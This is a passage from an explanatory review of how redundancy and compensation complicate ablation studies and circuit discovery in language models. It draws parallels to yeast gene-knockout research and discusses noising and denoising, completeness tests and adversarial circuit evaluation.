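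To detect compensation, a researcher also has to remove the second group of 25 by itself. In this example, that causes a loss of 9.50, and the two separate losses add up to exactly the joint loss of 12.75. If the joint loss were 30, the two groups would have been compensating for each other, as the Name Movers and their backups did in GPT-2 small. The comparison should use loss or logits, because accuracy can fall suddenly even if every removal does the same harm.

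Retraining after pruning makes evidence of compensation or specialisation harder to interpret. If a network recovers, the surviving neurons may have learned the missing function during retraining, so recovery doesn't show that they could perform it before. Retraining can also hide specialisation by restoring performance on inputs in the retraining data. *From LLMs to LRMs* found that recovery was most effective with retraining on the original training corpus.

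Hooker and colleagues continued to train their networks during pruning, and even the deleted weights kept receiving updates. Their results therefore show what a network can learn with fewer weights rather than what the deleted weights were doing. SparseGPT has a milder form of this problem because it adjusts the remaining weights. The clearest evidence about what the deleted parts did comes from testing the pruned network on many kinds of input before changing the remaining weights.

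## The same question in yeast gene knockouts

Geneticists faced the same question when they began deleting genes. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and a cell can lose any one of roughly 80% of them and still grow in ordinary laboratory conditions. Either other genes compensate for the loss, or the deleted gene matters only in conditions that the laboratory doesn't reproduce. The nutrient medium corresponds to the evaluation set, and growth to the network's performance.

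Much of this research concerns metabolism. Many genes encode an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and deleting such a gene removes its enzyme. The cell may survive because a duplicate gene encodes another enzyme for the same reaction, because other reactions can make the same product, or because the cell wasn't using the reaction.

### Predicting the effect of a deletion

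Papp, Pál and Hurst (2004), in *Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability*, estimated how common each of these reasons is, using a computer model of yeast metabolism. The unknowns in such a model are the reaction rates, or fluxes. In a steady state, the cell uses up each intermediate substance as fast as it makes it, so

*S* · *v* = 0, with *a* ≤ *v* ≤ *b*.

Here *v* lists the fluxes, *S* records how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or consumes, and *a* and *b* are limits, such as how fast the cell can absorb sugar. Many sets of fluxes satisfy these conditions, and the method picks the one that gives the fastest growth. To simulate a deletion, the researcher sets the flux of the affected reaction to zero and solves the problem again.

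Suppose a cell absorbs 10 units of sugar an hour. Route A can convert all of it into new cell material, and route B can convert 80%. The intact cell uses A and grows at a rate of 10. Without A it grows at 8, without B it still grows at 10, and without either it doesn't grow. If the medium instead contains a nutrient that only B can process, deleting B alone stops growth. The same model can therefore simulate both a second deletion and a change of environment.

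Papp and colleagues' model correctly predicted the effect of deletion for 88% of the genes they studied. They estimated that 37% to 68% of dispensable genes matter in conditions outside the laboratory, 15% to 28% have duplicates that compensate for their loss, and 4% to 17% are dispensable because the cell can reroute through other reactions. For over half of the genes that were unimportant in a nutrient-rich medium, the model predicted conditions in which they would matter.

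The 88% is less impressive than it seems because most deletions are harmless. If 80% are harmless, always predicting "no effect" would be right 80% of the time. In *Metabolic functions of duplicate genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Kuepfer, Sauer and Blank (2005) tested an early flux model against deletion experiments in five media. It correctly predicted 90% to 96% of the harmless deletions but only 40% to 53% of the lethal ones. Their corrected version correctly predicted 68% to 80% of the lethal deletions. Some of the remaining errors came from detours in the model that real cells don't use, which make rerouting look more common than it is.

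### Measuring which reactions run

A more direct approach is to measure the fluxes. Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005), in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, fed yeast glucose, 20% of which contained a heavier form of carbon. The pattern of heavy carbon in the cells' amino acids indicates which routes the carbon took. They measured fluxes through the main pathways this way and used a model to estimate the fluxes in the rest of the network.

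Only 339 of the 745 reactions were active on glucose. Deleting a gene whose only reaction is inactive has no effect on growth in that medium, just as ablating a silent neuron has no effect on the output. Blank and colleagues conclude that metabolic genes seem dispensable mainly because their reactions are inactive.

They then looked for compensation among the active reactions, using 367 strains that each lacked one gene. On glucose, 227 of the strains grew. Of the 196 strains whose missing gene had a duplicate, 92% grew, compared with 27% of the 171 whose missing gene had none. Blank and colleagues attributed about 75% of the survival they could explain to duplicates and 25% to alternative pathways.

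For 37 of the surviving strains, they also measured the fluxes after the deletion. Deleting *ZWF1*, which has no duplicate, blocks one branch of a pathway that makes building blocks for the cell, and flux through another branch reversed to supply them. When the deleted gene had a duplicate, the fluxes usually stayed the same, which indicates that the duplicate's enzyme was carrying out the reaction. A growth test alone could not have distinguished these two forms of compensation.

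### Trying many more environments

The other approach is to keep deleting one gene at a time but test the strains in more conditions. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, ran 1,144 tests on collections of deletion strains exposed to chemicals or environmental stress. They found that 97% of gene deletions measurably affected growth, and suggest that nearly every gene is needed for optimal growth in at least one condition.

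The proportion depends heavily on which conditions researchers include and how small an effect they count. Harrison, Papp and colleagues (2007), in *Plasticity of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast*, compiled earlier screens that covered 31 conditions, none of them drug treatments. Of 4,823 genes that yeast could lose in rich medium, 963 (20%) were essential, or caused a strong growth defect when deleted, in at least one condition.

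Wang and Zhang (2009), in *Abundant Indispensable Redundancies in Cellular Metabolic Networks*, note that most of Hillenmeyer and colleagues' conditions were drug treatments, probably unlike anything yeast encounters in nature. They also warn against taking the 97% as proof that yeast has no redundancy, because a gene that matters under one drug can still have a working substitute in ordinary medium.

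A large screen is also more likely to produce a false positive, as is looking for the worst-hit of 365 image classes. If a gene with no effect went through 1,000 tests, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false positive, it would have a 63% chance of showing at least one apparent effect.

### Deleting pairs of genes in many environments

Harrison and colleagues used a flux model to simulate every single and double deletion among 672 genes in 53 nutrient environments. They found 98 synthetically lethal pairs, in which a cell can survive the loss of either gene but not both. Only 14% of the pairs were synthetically lethal in every environment, and half were lethal in only one or two. Testing a single environment would miss 56% of the pairs on average.

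Their laboratory experiments show two reasons why an interaction can depend on the environment. The genes *CHO2* and *PCT1* belong to two pathways that make the same component of cell membranes. In rich medium, each gene can compensate for the loss of the other. The *PCT1* pathway needs the nutrient choline, however, so deleting *CHO2* alone slows growth in a minimal medium without it. Both explanations, compensation and specialisation for untested conditions, therefore hold for *CHO2*.

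The second reason is that the environment can supply what both genes normally provide. *SAM1* and *SAM2* encode two enzymes that make the same substance. Cells that lack both genes can't grow in rich medium unless the researcher adds that substance.

The simulated percentages are approximate. Harrison and colleagues checked 49 predicted interactions against new or published experiments, and 24 were correct. Some of the other predictions failed because of a third gene. For instance, deleting *CHO2* and *CPT1* together did not produce the predicted defect in rich medium. *CPT1* has a duplicate, *EPT1*, and deleting all three genes slowed growth much more than deleting any two. A negative result from a double deletion can therefore be ambiguous in the same way as one from a single deletion.

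Güell, Sagués and Serrano (2014), in *Essential Plasticity and Redundancy of Metabolism Unveiled by Synthetic Lethality Analysis*, ran a similar simulation for the bacterium *E. coli*, deleting pairs of reactions in one minimal medium. The lethal pairs fell into two groups that match dormant backups and parallel copies, and backups were more common.

Larger experiments suggest that compensation in yeast depends less on the environment than Harrison and colleagues' simulations imply. In *Environmental robustness of the global yeast genetic interaction network*, Costanzo, Hou and colleagues (2021) tested 30,000 gene pairs in 14 conditions, including a different food source and several drugs. They counted a pair as interacting if deleting both genes changed growth by more or less than the separate deletions would predict. According to *Cells are more resilient to environmental changes than previously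 thought*, a summary by IRB Barcelona, one of the institutes involved, over 90% of the interactions already found in standard conditions persisted, and only 7% were new.

One likely reason for the difference is that Harrison and colleagues simulated metabolic genes and varied the nutrients, which directly determine which reactions can run, while Costanzo and colleagues sampled genes from all major cell processes. But even among metabolic genes, some compensation is stable across media. Kuepfer and colleagues studied 52 families of duplicates whose reactions were essential according to their model. In 32 families, the cell survived the loss of any one member in all five media. Two families provided backup in only some media, and in the other 18, one member was essential despite having duplicates.

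More extreme conditions may change the interactions more. *Genetic interaction profiles of regulatory kinases differ between environmental conditions* (2020) reports experiments on yeast that was short of nutrients or starving. The interactions did not correlate significantly with those in the standard map, although the two studies also measured fitness differently.

### Why a later analysis found more redundancy

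Wang and Zhang simulated the removal of each of 632 yeast reactions in 100,000 nutrient conditions. They counted a reaction as redundant only if the cell could still make every component it needs for growth without it in every condition. This definition is stricter than those used in earlier studies, but 295 reactions (47%) still met it. Of the rest, 313 were essential in some conditions and 24 in all of them.

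Wang and Zhang explain that the earlier estimates from Papp and colleagues and from Blank and colleagues covered only reactions that were active in a rich or minimal medium, which are more likely to be essential. Their own analysis included every reaction that could run in some medium, so it also counted alternative routes that were inactive in the earlier studies. Duplicate genes can't explain Wang and Zhang's 47%, because removing a reaction removes every enzyme that catalyses it.

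A reaction is "redundant" here if the cell can grow without it, even if it grows more slowly. Route A in the earlier example would qualify, although losing it reduces growth by 20%. Of the 295 reactions, 89 were like Route A in that removing one lowered the maximum growth rate by more than 1% in at least one condition.

The maximum also assumes that the cell adjusts perfectly to the deletion. Wang and Zhang therefore repeated the calculation, keeping fluxes as close as possible to those of the intact cell by minimising the sum of the squared changes. Removing any one of another 166 reactions then lowered growth by more than 1% in at least one simulated condition. Removing any of the remaining 40 reactions, 6% of the network, made no appreciable difference in any condition. The estimate of redundancy falls from 47% to 6% when the measure changes from survival to growth and the cell can't fully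 readjust.

The cell also could not lose all 295 redundant reactions at once. Wang and Zhang could remove an average of about 214, one at a time in random order, before every remaining reaction was essential in at least one condition.

### What carries over to neural networks

This experimental design carries over well to neural networks. A researcher can test several sets of ablated neurons on several kinds of input, with conditional co-ablation as the counterpart of a double knockout. The earlier neural experiments mostly varied only the ablated set or only the input. Zhou and colleagues removed single units and scored 365 classes, while Gong and colleagues removed combinations of heads on a narrow set of prompts. In yeast, neither design alone would have shown that *CHO2* is replaceable in one medium and important in another.

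Recording activations and direct effects during each run would serve the same purpose as Blank and colleagues' flux measurements, and would be much easier than tracing carbon through a cell. The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Yeast has about 18 million gene pairs, and testing them in one standard condition took over 15 years. Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 6,000 times as many pairs of neurons. Costanzo and colleagues made their task manageable by choosing genes that represented all the major cell processes, but nobody has a similar catalogue of what most neurons do.

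Cells can also compensate in ways that an ablated network can't. A cell can respond to a deletion by switching on other genes, and over generations its descendants can acquire mutations that restore growth. An ablated network's remaining weights stay the same, so it can compensate only through how its remaining components respond to changed inputs. Ablation is therefore closer to Wang and Zhang's calculation with minimal changes in flux, while retraining after pruning is closer to their calculation with perfect adjustment.

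The proportions don't carry over, because natural selection preserves genes and training shapes neurons. Wang and Zhang calculate how rarely a gene can be useful and still survive. Suppose mutations break a fraction *u* of the working copies in each generation, and the gene matters once every *n* generations. Between those times, the share of broken copies rises by about *un*. In cells with two copies of each gene, only those with two broken copies suffer. If the share of broken copies is *q* and the loss of fitness is *s*, selection removes about *sq*². The two effects balance when

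*q* = √(*un*/*s*).

For yeast, *u* is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. If losing the gene lowers fitness by 1% when it is needed, *q* stays below one half as long as the gene is needed at least once every 63,000 generations or so. Mutations eventually destroy a gene that is never needed.

Neurons don't disappear in this way, because engineers fix their number before training and ordinary training doesn't delete the ones that do nothing. Models trained with Muon, for example, contain dead neurons. Inert neurons could therefore be much more common than useless genes, and Hillenmeyer and colleagues' 97% figure is no reason to expect that most silent neurons have a function on some untested input.

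## Circuit claims when components can replace one another

Most methods for finding circuits drop any component whose removal barely changes the behaviour. If two components are parallel copies, a method that tests each with the other in place drops both, while a method that makes each removal permanent drops the first and keeps the second. Either way, the circuit lacks at least one component that the intact model uses, and it will usually lack dormant backups too.

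### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers can copy activations between two prompts in either direction, and that the direction affects which components they find. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

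Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections in a circuit into three kinds of logic gate. In each gate, several components feed a later one. An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are, an OR gate is active if at least one is, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. With two inputs *A*₁ and *A*₂, their toy versions are

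AND = ReLU(*A*₁ + *A*₂ − 1)

OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − *A*₁ − *A*₂)

ADDER = ReLU(*A*₁ + *A*₂).

Every input is 0 in the corrupted run. In the clean run every input is 1, except that the ADDER's second input is 1.5.

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

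Noising therefore finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods find the inputs of the ADDER. The OR gate is the capped sum used earlier to illustrate parallel copies.

Denoising can find redundant components however many there are. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, the output depends on whether a margin is positive. The margin starts at −1, and each of *n* redundant carriers adds 1.5. Restoring any one carrier raises the margin to 0.5, enough to flip the output. With ten carriers the margin is 14, and removing nine would still leave it at 0.5, so an ablation study would have to remove all ten together to flip the output. Denoising can find each carrier in a single run.

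### What discovery methods keep

Most automatic methods rely on noising. Chen and colleagues compared three of them on the toy gates. ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any whose loss changes the output by less than a threshold. On an OR gate, it removes whichever input it tests first and keeps the other. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, up to a limit. It also keeps one input, and which one depends on its starting values. Edge attribution patching estimates each connection's effect from a derivative, with all the other connections in place. When both inputs are 1, a small change in either leaves the capped sum at 1, so the derivative is zero and the method finds neither input.

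To address this, Chen and colleagues run a method with both noising and denoising and compare the results. If only noising finds a connection, they assign it to an AND gate; if only denoising finds it, to an OR gate; and if both do, to an ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will mislabel them as AND.

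In GPT-2 small, the labelled connections behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Removing one input of an OR gate had little effect, removing one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, and the damage to an ADDER grew with each removal. OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, whereas AND gates joined heads with different jobs.

The share of each gate depended on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. Edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR connections, and Edge Pruning also found few AND connections. Chen and colleagues explain that these two methods favour connections with large individual effects, which OR connections rarely have. We therefore can't use these shares to measure how much redundancy the model contains.

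Combining the two directions made the circuits more consistent. On the "Mary and John" sentences, pairs of 1,000-connection circuits that Edge Pruning found from different random starts differed by about 90 more connections with noising alone than with the combined method. But the combined circuits generally reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

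### A backup that neither direction finds

Denoising restores a component to its clean-run value, so it can't reveal a component that was inactive in that run. In the four-neuron network, let *x* = 1 be the clean input and *x* = 0 the corrupted one. Neuron *a* is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so restoring it raises the output from 0 to 1. The backup, *b* = ReLU(*x* − *a*), is 0 in both runs. Copying its activation from either run to the other replaces 0 with 0, so the combined method finds *a* but misses *b*.

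ACDC's permanent removals don't help here, because ACDC removes connections rather than neurons and works backwards from the output. When it tests the connection from *b* to the output, *b* still receives the intact value of *a* and is still 0.

A backup that is active but masked, like the one in Gong and colleagues' proof, is easier to find than a fully dormant one, which appears only when the researcher disables the components it backs up. If the corrupted prompt switches off both the masked backup and the primary components, restoring the backup will bring back the behaviour. GPT-2 small's Backup Name Movers are also partly active without any ablation, and some of Chen and colleagues' OR gates feed into them.

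### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues' completeness test can show that a backup is missing, even if it doesn't identify the backup. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the model, *C* the circuit and *K* a set of the circuit's components. The incompleteness score for *K* is

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|,

and a complete circuit has a low score for every possible *K*.

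Niels and Iván give an example with a backup component in their post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. Component *A* does half of a task. Component *B*₁ does the other half, and *B*₂ takes over if *B*₁ is missing. The score is 1 for the whole task and 0.5 for half of it. The circuit containing *A* and *B*₁ scores 1, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. If a researcher removes *B*₁ from both, the circuit's score falls to 0.5 while the model's stays at 1. This difference shows that the circuit is incomplete.

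GPT-2 small's name circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million choices of *K*, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The scores were low when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to increase the score as much as possible. Some of these sets scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is far from complete even though it includes the eight backups.

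Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have preferred the circuit with no backups. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the head-by-head search produced similarly high incompleteness scores for both circuits. In Gong and colleagues' version of the test, the incompleteness of an incomplete name circuit fell from 0.47 to 0.24 when they added the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation.

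Like Arora and colleagues, Chen and colleagues remove the whole circuit at once and measure how badly the model then performs. If the circuit omits a parallel copy or a backup, the behaviour survives and the circuit fails the test. But a circuit can pass without containing everything the behaviour needs. It can include only one input from each AND gate, because removing that input is enough to disable the gate.

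### Why minimality conflicts with listing backups

A complete circuit must include every backup, but the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains none. Niels and Iván describe the requirement to include backups as a debatable design decision.

Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality avoids the contradiction because the researcher may remove other components first. In the example above, *B*₂ passes because removing it has an effect once *B*₁ is gone. Every head in their name circuit passed this test, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

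This definition can count useless components as necessary. Niels and Iván imagine a model that adds the outputs of three components. One does the task perfectly alone, and the other two always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either constant makes the answer wrong, so each counts as necessary, yet removing both changes nothing. To catch this, a researcher would have to test groups of components as well as single ones.

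### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, from transformers built to run known programs. The other four came from trained transformers: the name circuit, one that continues repeated sequences, one that predicts variable names in Python documentation, and one that completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

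They test equivalence by checking whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often. To test independence, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's score is statistically unrelated to the full model's score. If the two scores are related, some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit.

The minimality test adds a random path, assumed to be useless, to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the path's connections. The test repeats this many times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary unless removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals.

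| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the circuits from trained models passed all three tests, and the only two that passed any came from very small transformers. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because a test can miss a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests do so.

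Some of the failures are less serious than they look. A circuit fails the equivalence test if it scores even slightly below the model on nearly every sentence. The minimality test removes one connection while leaving all the others in place, so a circuit can fail for correctly including two parallel copies. The name circuit includes backups by design, which may partly explain its failure. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about 50% of those in the later-years circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

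The name circuit's failure on independence is more serious, because listing extra components can't explain it. It fits Gong and colleagues' finding that about half the logit difference remained after they removed all the Name Movers and known backups.

Shi and colleagues also found that the name and later-years circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. These two circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they fail the strict tests.

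### Several circuits for one task

A different group, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for several circuits that do the same task in GPT-2. They required each circuit to work alone, with every other connection set to zero, and they call such circuits "sheaves". Their search adjusts how likely each connection is to be in the circuit. It minimises a sum of four penalties: for wrong answers, for using many connections, for leaving the rest of the model able to do the task, and for overlap with circuits already found. The overlap penalty is

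(1/|*E*|) × Σ *σ*(*l*ₑ),

where |*E*| is the number of connections in the model, *σ*(*l*ₑ) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search favours connection *e*, and the sum covers the connections in the earlier circuit.

On the "Mary and John" sentences, the search found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other eight tasks and subtasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and accuracy was at least 91%.

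*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes these circuits as alternatives that are already active in the intact model, unlike dormant backups. But removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should have kept working. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere with the second circuit when the first is gone.

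Repeating the search 20 times produced circuits that together used 7,382 connections, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. The paper takes this as evidence against a common core. But each circuit contained about 3% of the model's connections, so 20 random selections would almost certainly have shared none. The 11 shared connections alone were also over 90% accurate, and three of them reached 86.7%.

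These three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to an attention head, and from the head to the output. The head is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. Without the other attention heads, it receives no signal about where to attend, so it probably attends to every word equally and lowers the repeated name's logit twice. This would usually give the right answer, but the intact model relies mainly on Name Movers that raise the logit of the right name. A circuit can therefore do a task differently from the model it came from.

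*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. It found accurate circuits without them once the researchers separated the sentences by the order of the names. But if the order never changes, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

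Circuits also overlap more when they have to match the model more closely. With Edge Pruning, the two least similar name circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the search scored only the answer to the task. That figure rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so some of the variety among circuits comes from scoring only the answer.

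The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can give the same answers. If each connection adds something to the right answer's lead over the alternatives, different sets of connections can add up to almost the same lead. For example, contributions of 1 and 6 give the same lead as contributions of 3 and 4. The number of possible sets grows so quickly with the size of the model that nearly equal totals become inevitable, and sets with nearly equal totals give the same answer if the lead is large enough.

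Calling a small set of connections "the circuit for a task" is therefore too strong if the only evidence is that the set performs the task. "A circuit that can do this task" would be safer. Different circuits may still share a mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found for a copying task. A circuit may also not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a case in Google's Gemma-2 models where the same components formed the circuit for both the name task and a test of Boolean logic. Circuits made of neurons overlapped much less between tasks.

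### What a circuit claim needs to predict

A circuit may accurately describe how the intact model produces its answer even if it doesn't predict what happens after an ablation. Gong and colleagues make this distinction themselves. On this view, the three Name Movers do move the name in the intact GPT-2 small, and the backups that take over when someone removes them belong to a separate explanation of the damaged model.

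This defence is reasonable, but it needs suitable evidence. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it also measures a damaged model. The three-connection circuit shows that a good score on this test doesn't establish how the intact model works. Direct effects measured in the intact model are better evidence, although they miss copies that only denoising or joint ablation would reveal.

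To explain why the unmodified model gave a particular answer, a researcher needs to identify the components that were active at the time, including parallel copies, but not the dormant backups. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to identify the backups too, because they would otherwise take over once the active components were removed.

Chen and colleagues describe a case where knowing about copies would help with editing. Suppose one task uses a connection that interferes with another task. If the connection is an input to an OR gate in the first task, an engineer can remove it without harming that task, because another input will keep the gate active. A circuit that lists only that input would make the conflict seem unavoidable.

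A circuit chosen by its components' effects on the output may leave out components needed to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. Mueller studied a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. The circuit included a feature for what comes next in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computed that feature. When Mueller searched for what activates the feature, instead of what changes the output, the new circuit included detectors for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. It also suggested that the feature responds mainly to numbers, rather than to ordered sequences in general.

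Mueller suggests that someone who only wants to edit or prune a model may need to find only the components with a direct effect on the output. If other components can compensate, this is safe only for the first deletion, because each deletion can change which of the remaining components matter.

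## Circuit claims drawn from a narrow set of prompts

A circuit can pass every test on the prompts a researcher chose and still lack components that the model needs on other prompts. Suppose a researcher tests the four-neuron network only on inputs with *r* = 0 and proposes a circuit made of *a* and *b*. The circuit is faithful, because the other two neurons contribute nothing on these inputs. It is complete, because removing *a*, *b* or both has the same effect on the circuit as on the network. It is minimal, because removing either neuron changes the output once the other has been removed. But when *r* = 1, the network's output is 1 higher than the circuit's, because the circuit lacks the specialist *s*.

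Including a few such inputs may not reveal the problem, because an average over all the prompts dilutes rare failures.

### Looking for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the full model's. They tested three published circuits: GPT-2 small's circuits for predicting a name and a later year, and a small transformer's circuit for Python documentation. They tried all one million pairings of 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones for each circuit. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt, set every connection outside the circuit to its value on the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.

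| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the worst pairs for the name circuit involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but active in romantic ones. That would be specialisation, but they did not identify the components.

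The replacement values could also cause such failures. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. Li and Janson call this spoofing. For the name circuit, the romantic pattern was even clearer in earlier runs with a fixed corrupted prompt, so the clean prompts are probably at least partly responsible.

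The name circuit's mean of 5.15 is high partly because this test is stricter than the original one. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of two names, whereas KL divergence covers every possible next token. The corrupted prompts also changed the place and the object, not just the names. The divergence can therefore be large even when the circuit chooses the right name.

The later-years circuit did best. Its worst cases pair a late year in the clean prompt, such as 94, with an early one in the corrupted prompt, such as 01, which explains their high KL divergence. If the model divided its probability evenly among the five years after 94, and the circuit among the 98 years after 01, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

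uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many prompts such a search needs. With 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Their million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they conservatively count them as 1,000 independent samples. The name prompts also used just eight objects, so no number of samples would show what happens with a ninth.

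### Different circuits that do the same job

Researchers can also look for specialisation by extracting a separate circuit for each kind of input and comparing the circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that the circuits for rare and common words can differ even when the model processes both in the same way, and calls this misleading difference "phantom specialization".

The study used a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth word. In each of four conditions, all the words come from a single frequency band, so word frequency varies between conditions while the task stays the same. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands and weights words by their frequency in the training data. The researchers ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in five Pythia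 models, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the connections found in either one, while two circuits extracted from different prompts in the same band shared 39%. The frequency band had a statistically reliable effect on which connections ACDC selected, but the effect was small compared with the variation between repeated extractions.

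Compensation can produce differences like these. Suppose two parallel copies can each do the task, and ACDC's threshold is 0.01. On common words, losing the first copy changes the output by 0.009, so ACDC removes it and then has to keep the second. On rare words, losing the first copy changes the output by 0.011 and losing the second changes it by 0.009, so ACDC keeps the first and removes the second. The two circuits have nothing in common, although either would work on both kinds of word.

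### Testing each circuit on the other inputs

To check for this, the researchers ran a cross-condition transfer test. They started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, added the connections that appeared in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four. Transfer efficiency is

average gain on the other conditions / gain on the connections' own condition.

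It is close to 1 if the added connections help equally everywhere, and close to 0 if they help only where ACDC found them.

| Model | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 81% |
| 160M | 30.4 points | 28.2 points | 93% |
| 410M | 45.0 points | 43.4 points | 96% |
| 1B | 51.3 points | 48.5 points | 94% |
| 1.4B | 75.6 points | 73.3 points | 97% |

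Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The connections that seemed specific to one band were therefore useful, but they helped almost equally with every band. Most were also unstable, with 87% to 93% appearing in just one of the three extractions.

By themselves, the connections common to all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of that accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. This fits the example of parallel copies, where keeping only the connections found in every circuit would discard both copies.

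In the largest model, complete circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while those from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. A researcher who tested only common words would still have reported a circuit that often failed on rare ones.

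A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on the connections' own condition also remained. The paper calls it a side effect of resample ablation, because it shrank to at most 1.2 points with zero ablation. This drop is weak evidence for that explanation in the three largest models, because zero ablation reduced their accuracy almost to nothing, so little advantage was possible. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model.

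The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time. The copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words, but not that earlier layers compute it the same way.

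A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and only one of the five models had a significant advantage (1.9 points) on the circuit's own band.

### Would the test detect two different mechanisms?

As a positive control for the transfer test, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which one to use. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copies the word after it. Under the other, it uses only the final word to look up the answer in a table it memorised during training.

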